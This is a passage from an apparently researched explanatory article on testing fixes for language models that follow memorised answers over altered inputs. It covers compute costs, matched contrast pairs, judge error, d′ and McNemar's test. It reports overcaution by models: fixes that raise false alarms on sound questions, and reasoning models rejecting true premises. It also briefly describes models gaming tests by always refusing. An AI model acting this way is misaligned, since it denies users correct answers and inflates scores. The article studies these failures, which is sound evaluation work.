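A model with 40 layers, a width of 5,120 and two bytes per number needs about 0.8 MB of cache per token. A 4,000-token document takes up 3.3 GB, but CAD's second cache holds only the question and the answer so far. If those total 200 tokens, the second cache adds 0.16 GB, or about 5%. With an altered puzzle, the two caches would be similar in size, but both would be small.

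The times that Khandelwal and colleagues report are harder to interpret. On 500 questions with conflicting passages, CAD averaged 1.23 seconds, AdaCAD 1.24 and their own method, CoCoA, 1.63. They give these as seconds per token, but that would be extremely slow for a model of this size, so the figures are more likely seconds per question. The two runs were also simultaneous, on separate processors, which shortens the wait but uses twice the hardware. They report no time for ordinary decoding as a comparison.

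An adaptive push still requires the second run, because the program needs both sets of predictions to decide what to do. In Tao and Agrawal's method, if the two predictions are similar and the one made without the passage is confident, the program uses that one. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the passage if that one is confident, and it applies a CAD-style push only when neither rule applies. They found that the push was rarely needed, so most of the extra computation goes to choosing between two ordinary predictions.

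Methods that compare more than two predictions need more computation. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024) presents one that can also decline to answer, and in tests it took up to three times as long as a single run. Using a smaller model for the comparison can greatly reduce the added computation. The decoding method in *DoubtLess* compares two runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and uses the difference to adjust a 32-billion-parameter model, which adds only about 4% to the computation. But this method is designed to shorten reasoning, and a small model's prior may be too different from the larger model's to correct it.

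Computation can be included in the break-even share. If the extra cost per input is worth *κ* points of accuracy to the developer, a fix pays only if

$$p>\frac{l+\kappa}{g+l}$$

For AdaCAD on Llama3-70B, valuing the extra computation at one point raises the break-even share from 14% to about 22%. The value of *κ* depends on how else the developer could spend the money, such as on running a larger model that makes fewer mistakes.

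### Extra calls for checking premises

Premise checking takes one model call to extract the assumptions, one to check each assumption and one to answer, so a question with three assumptions needs five calls instead of one. FP Identification needs two. Each check outputs a single word, so nearly all of its computation goes to processing the input. With retrieval, the input includes the retrieved passages, which the model has to process again for each assumption unless the program can reuse the cache. Retrieval also adds a search before the first check can start.

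Longer reasoning is an alternative to extra calls, but it seems to help only modestly. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models were 2 to 11% more accurate than other models and still failed to challenge 26 to 42% of false premises. In the fact-checking test on Cancer-Myth, Gemini with reasoning rejected 98 of 100 false assumptions, up from 93, but accepted only 25 of 116 true ones, down from 38, so the developer would pay for more computation and get more false alarms.

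## How to test a fix on matched altered and unaltered inputs

A program that replies "this question has no solution" to everything gets a perfect score on a test of only unsolvable questions. Altered but solvable puzzles are harder to cheat on, but a model can still gain points by avoiding the usual answer whenever it recognises a puzzle. Only ordinary questions expose these habits, and neither Douglas and colleagues nor Mukhopadhyay and colleagues published results for their fixes on them.

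### From minimal pairs to contrast sets

Matched testing is older than language models. To show that a difference in sound matters in a language, linguists find a minimal pair, two words such as "pat" and "bat" that differ only in that sound and mean different things. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to test questions.

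Experts took questions from ten existing tests and changed each one slightly, usually so that the right answer changed too. In a test about pictures, for example, a true sentence about two chow dogs facing each other becomes false if "dogs" becomes "cats" or "two" becomes "three". A question and its changed versions form a contrast set, and a model gets credit for the set only if it answers all of them correctly.

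| Score of a leading model of the time (%) | Original questions | Changed questions | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Numerical questions about a text (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last row shows why it helps to score whole sets. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". A program that always chose "talks" would get one sentence right in every pair, so its average accuracy would be 50% and its pair score would be zero.

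The real program came close to this. If its two accuracy scores cover the same 150 pairs, it got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of them. It got both right in 17%, but at the same two accuracy rates it would have got both right in about 30% if its successes on the two sentences were independent. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the program had a fixed preference for one of the words and that what followed "with" almost never changed its choice.

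Gardner and colleagues also checked whether the changed questions were just harder. For four of the tests, team members who hadn't written the changes answered at least 100 original questions and a changed version of each. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the changed versions, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2. For most tests, a changed question took one to three minutes to write, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand.

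A contrast set can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can write every possible change to an input. Likewise, a fix that causes no new errors in a test may still cause some on other questions.

### Writing the pairs

To test a fix, the tester takes an ordinary question, changes one condition, and writes down the right answer to each version before running any model. If the altered version changes two things, the tester can't tell from a wrong answer which one the model missed, which is why the reviewers of *RPCBench* threw out requests with several competing faults. Some altered questions should have a new answer and others no answer, so that a model can't score well by always refusing them or always answering them.

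Gardner and colleagues advise against choosing changes based on where a model fails, since the test would then measure that model's peculiarities. They recommend labelling each change by type. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 when a change added a reasoning step but 47.3 when it reordered events. A fix could likewise help with one type of change and do nothing for another.

Each version in a pair also needs a rewording that keeps its answer, so the question about the two cars becomes four questions. The rewordings help test whether the fix makes a model respond to the changed condition or to any unfamiliar wording.

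| | Familiar wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary: about 2.3 hours** | Two cars start 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. When do they meet? | Two vans leave towns 300 km apart on the same straight road, each heading for the other's town, at 60 and 70 km/h. When do they pass? |
| **Altered: never** | Two cars start 300 km apart and drive away from each other at 60 and 70 km/h. When do they meet? | Two vans leave towns 300 km apart on the same straight road, each heading away from the other's town, at 60 and 70 km/h. When do they pass? |

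If a fix makes the model flag a problem in the case where the vans do pass each other, it has made the model treat new wording itself as a sign of a problem. Watanabe's reversed and control drawings allow a similar check for pictures.

The two halves of a pair may still differ in a way that reveals the answer, as the stated loads did in Yang and Wang's first set of engineering problems. To check for this, researchers can train a simple classifier to separate altered from ordinary questions by their words alone, then test it on new pairs. If it succeeds, a language model could also tell them apart without understanding the questions. The clue might be a word such as "already" or "not" that writers tend to add when they alter a puzzle. Writers can balance it by including some pairs in which the ordinary version contains that word.

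### Running the pairs

The model should answer every question under at least three conditions: without the fix, with it, and with a neutral instruction of the same length. The neutral instruction could state that the question follows and that the reply should be in English. Any added sentence can change a model's answers, so comparing its results with the fix's shows how much of the change comes from the content of the fix. For a decoding method, the equivalent is to run the same software at α = 0, which should reproduce ordinary decoding exactly. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the program or a difference between the prompts.

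Anyone tuning the strength or wording of a fix should use different pairs from those in the final test, and keep both versions of a question in the same set so that the test doesn't contain near-copies of the tuning questions. The tuning set also needs both altered and unaltered questions. In tests by Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, a prompt tuned only on flawed questions nearly halved the grade on sound ones. A search for the best α should include zero, in case the model does best with no push.

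The judge that marks the replies, whether a person or a program, can create an effect that isn't there. Suppose it accepts a share *s* of the right answers and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is *A*, the judge reports

$$A_{\text{reported}} = s\,A + f\,(1-A)$$

With *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, a true accuracy of 40% appears as 39.2%. If a fix makes the replies longer and more hedged, and the judge starts to accept 15% of the wrong ones, the same 40% appears as 47%. That is a gain of almost eight points with no change in true accuracy. A tester can correct for this by marking a sample by hand from each half, with and without the fix, estimating *s* and *f* for each of the four groups, and solving the equation for *A*.

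Low false-alarm rates are especially sensitive to judging errors. The judges for *RPCBench* agreed with human annotators on 82.6% of 500 replies. If they wrongly marked even 1% of the replies to sound requests as objections, that error rate would exceed the 0.55% false-alarm rate in that test.

Mechanical scoring can also mislead. Jiang and colleagues found that the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B answered in full sentences, so exact match marked nearly all its answers wrong. On correction cases, CAD seemed to raise the model's accuracy from 1.25% to 6.5%, but a score that gives partial credit for shared words rose only from 27.8 to 27.9. CAD probably just made a few more answers short enough to match.

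### How TriState-Bench establishes what a model knows

A model may get an altered question wrong because it follows its prior or because it can't solve the question at all. To separate these causes for questions of fact, Jiang and colleagues first found out what each model knew. Their benchmark, TriState-Bench, starts from 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms. They drew the subjects from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, because a language model generating the facts on its own would have favored famous subjects and supplied too few facts that the tested models didn't know.

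The model under test answers three phrasings of each question without a passage. For each phrasing, it gives one answer made of the most probable words and several by random sampling. A phrasing counts as known only if the first answer and enough of the sampled ones are right, and as unknown only if the first answer is wrong and few of the sampled ones are right.

Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as known if all three phrasings were known and unknown if all three were unknown, and they dropped the rest. Depending on the model, 11 to 20% of the facts were unknown. The researchers then attached a true or false passage to each fact.

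| Case | What the model knows | Passage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | fact unknown | true | Who found that stars are mostly hydrogen and helium? The passage names Cecilia Payne-Gaposchkin. |
| Resistance | fact known | false | Who was the first US president? The passage names John Adams. |
| Agreement | fact known | true | The same question, but the passage names George Washington. |

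Resistance and agreement cases ask the same questions with different passages, so they form matched pairs. Correction cases have to use other facts, which differ in subject. The models knew places unusually well and scientific terms unusually badly. A gap between a model's scores on correction and agreement cases may therefore come partly from the subject matter.

The sorting also depends on the scoring rule. When Jiang and colleagues sorted the facts, they accepted any reply that contained the right name, but in the final test they required an exact match. This is probably why Mistral-7B, without a passage, scored only 71.75% on facts it had answered correctly during sorting.

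TriState-Bench leaves out facts a model is unsure of, where a passage might well have the most influence. It also omits cases in which the passage and the prior are both wrong. The best reply in those cases would express doubt, which the benchmark doesn't score. All the questions are in English and have short answers, so the results provide little evidence about puzzles, instructions or long texts. And because each model gets its own selection of facts, two models' scores don't come from the same set of questions.

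The same preparation would suit altered puzzles. A tester can ask each ordinary puzzle in three phrasings and keep the puzzles the model always solves. If the model then gives the old answer to the altered version, prior override is the likely cause. The tester can check whether the model can solve the altered version by giving it the same problem in an unfamiliar story. If it solves the problem about vans but not the one about cars, it can do the calculation.

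### Comparing the scores

Suppose a model answers 100 matched pairs without a fix and then with each of two fixes. The numbers are invented.

| | No fix | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions right | 90 | 88 | 70 |
| Altered questions right | 40 | 62 | 80 |
| **Average accuracy** | **65%** | **75%** | **75%** |
| Pairs with both questions right | 35 | 59 | 52 |
| Hit rate | 45% | 68% | 84% |
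| False-alarm rate | 4% | 5% | 26% |
| d′ | 1.63 | 2.11 | 1.64 |
| Answers repaired (ordinary + altered) | – | 1 + 24 | 2 + 43 |
| Answers broken (ordinary + altered) | – | 3 + 2 | 22 + 3 |

Both fixes give the same average accuracy, but Fix A makes the model better at telling altered questions from ordinary ones. Fix B leaves d′, which measures this ability, almost unchanged and only makes the model more likely to object. Someone who tested only the altered questions would have chosen Fix B, even though it breaks five times as many correct answers as Fix A.

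A test should at least report accuracy on altered and unaltered inputs separately, but accuracy doesn't distinguish a needless objection from an arithmetic mistake. The false-alarm rate and d′ measure only objections, so they wouldn't detect that a fix makes the model calculate badly. They also require a rule for what counts as noticing an alteration. For example, a model that answers "never" to the question about the cars has noticed the change even if it doesn't comment on it.

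The share of pairs with both questions right helps identify a model that always or never objects, but it is less useful for comparing two fixes. Fix A got 88 ordinary and 62 altered questions right, so it could have anywhere from 50 to 62 fully correct pairs. Fix B got 70 and 80 right, so it could have anywhere from 50 to 70. Fix B could therefore have scored higher even though it broke 22 ordinary answers.

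The counts of repaired and broken answers come closest to measuring overcorrection, but they include answers that changed by chance. Suppose a model that samples its words at random gets a certain question right with probability *p*. Between two runs without any fix, its answer changes from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and from wrong to right with the same probability. If *p* is 0.9 for every question, a fix that does nothing will seem, on average, to break 9 answers in 100 and repair 9 others. Running the model twice without the fix shows how many such changes to expect.

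### McNemar's test on changed answers

In 1947, the psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test that compares how many answers went from right to wrong with how many went from wrong to right. It ignores answers that stayed right or stayed wrong. If the fix makes no difference, each changed answer is equally likely to have gone either way, so an imbalance is evidence that the fix had an effect.

Suppose a fix breaks 20 answers and repairs 8. The test statistic is

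$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{broken} - \text{repaired})^2}{\text{broken} + \text{repaired}} = \frac{(20-8)^2}{20+8} = \frac{144}{28} \approx 5.1$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the fix had no effect, so this imbalance is probably not due to chance. The formula is an approximation. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a probability of about 3.6% for an imbalance at least this large in either direction, and it is the better choice when fewer than about 25 answers have changed.

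The test gets much of its power from comparing the two runs question by question. If there were 500 questions, the model in this example might have gone from 400 right answers (80%) to 388 (77.6%). That 2.4-point drop would not be statistically significant in a test that treated the two runs as unrelated samples.

McNemar's test should be run on each half separately. With the halves combined, both invented fixes would count as significant improvements, with test statistics of 13.3 for Fix A and 5.7 for Fix B. On ordinary questions alone, Fix B breaks 22 answers and repairs 2, which gives a statistic of 16.7 and is strong evidence of harm. Fix A breaks 3 and repairs 1, far too few changes to judge.

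A fix can do harm even when the statistic is low. If it makes 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the statistic is zero.

### What a net gain can hide

An experiment in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (January 2026) shows how large these hidden losses can be. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had language models solve mathematics problems and cryptic crossword clues, then ran the models again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step."

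This isn't a direct test of overcorrection, because they hadn't altered the problems and the cue was a request for more thought rather than a closer reading. But they counted repaired and broken answers separately. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| | Accuracy (%), first run → with the cue | Repaired | Broken | Share of wrong answers repaired | Share of right answers broken |
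|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2 → 40.6 | 50,574 | 23,500 | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7 → 10.2 | 5,380 | 5,004 | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1 → 61.1 | 2,156 | 1,309 | 34% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2 → 40.0 | 27,106 | 36,439 | 22% | 37% |

With the cue, the smallest model lost 23% of its right answers in mathematics and corrected 23% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose by more than eight points because it had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At these rates, the cue would lower the accuracy of any model that started above roughly 51%. But the rates vary between models, and Qwen2.5-7B gained from a higher starting accuracy because it corrected a third of its wrong answers and lost only a sixth of its right ones.

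On crosswords, the half-point gain understates the cue's effect. The model lost 62% of its right answers and gained slightly more new ones on other items.

Chance probably accounts for some of these changes. Three of the four sampling temperatures allowed random variation, so a second run without the cue would also have changed some answers. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro argue that the gain in mathematics isn't just random flipping, and the size of the imbalance supports them. But the cue may not have caused all 23,500 breaks. A second run with a neutral sentence in place of the cue would give a fairer estimate of the cue's effect.

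The large counts also make the results look more certain than they are. The 320,000 pairs of answers in mathematics come from only 500 problems, each answered 640 times (eight samples at each of four temperatures and 20 stages of training). McNemar's test would give a statistic of about 9,900, but it assumes that the changed answers are independent, and 640 answers to the same problem are not.

McNemar's test gives 13.6 for the crosswords, which would normally be strong evidence of an improvement, but a single clue could have produced the entire net gain of 376 answers. The model worked on only 130 clues, and each clue accounts for 640 pairs of answers.

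A better method is to treat each problem as one unit. The tester calculates the net change for each problem, draws 500 problems at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and averages their changes. Repeating the draw several thousand times shows how much the result depends on which problems happened to be in the test. With matched pairs, the tester should draw whole pairs, because the two versions of a question are also related.

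### A minimum report

A report on a fix should give accuracy, false alarms, and repaired and broken answers for each half, including the run with the neutral instruction. It should also give the typical reply length, with and without the fix, and the share of replies that reached the length limit. For longer texts, people should compare replies without knowing which the fix produced. The report should count empty or garbled replies separately.

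The test should count every run of the model and every token it reads or writes, and measure the waiting time on the same hardware. These figures matter most for ordinary inputs, which will usually be the majority.

The report should then show how much overall accuracy changes at several shares of altered inputs, because the break-even share differs so much between fixes. For the two invented fixes, the changes would be as follows.

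| Share of altered inputs | Fix A (points) | Fix B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1.8 | −19.4 |
| 10% | +0.4 | −14.0 |
| 30% | +5.2 | −2.0 |
| 50% | +10.0 | +10.0 |

The fixes tie only at 50%, which is the share in any test made entirely of matched pairs.

When few inputs are altered, the result depends almost entirely on the loss on ordinary questions, and 100 pairs are too few to measure it. Fix A's two-point loss comes from three broken answers and one repaired. If 1% of inputs are altered and the fix gains 22 points on them, it does more good than harm only if it loses fewer than one in 450 ordinary answers. To be 95% confident that a fix breaks answers less often than that, a researcher would need to test about 1,350 ordinary questions and find no broken answers. The test should therefore include many more ordinary questions than altered ones. The extra questions take little work to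 add because nobody has to write altered versions of them.
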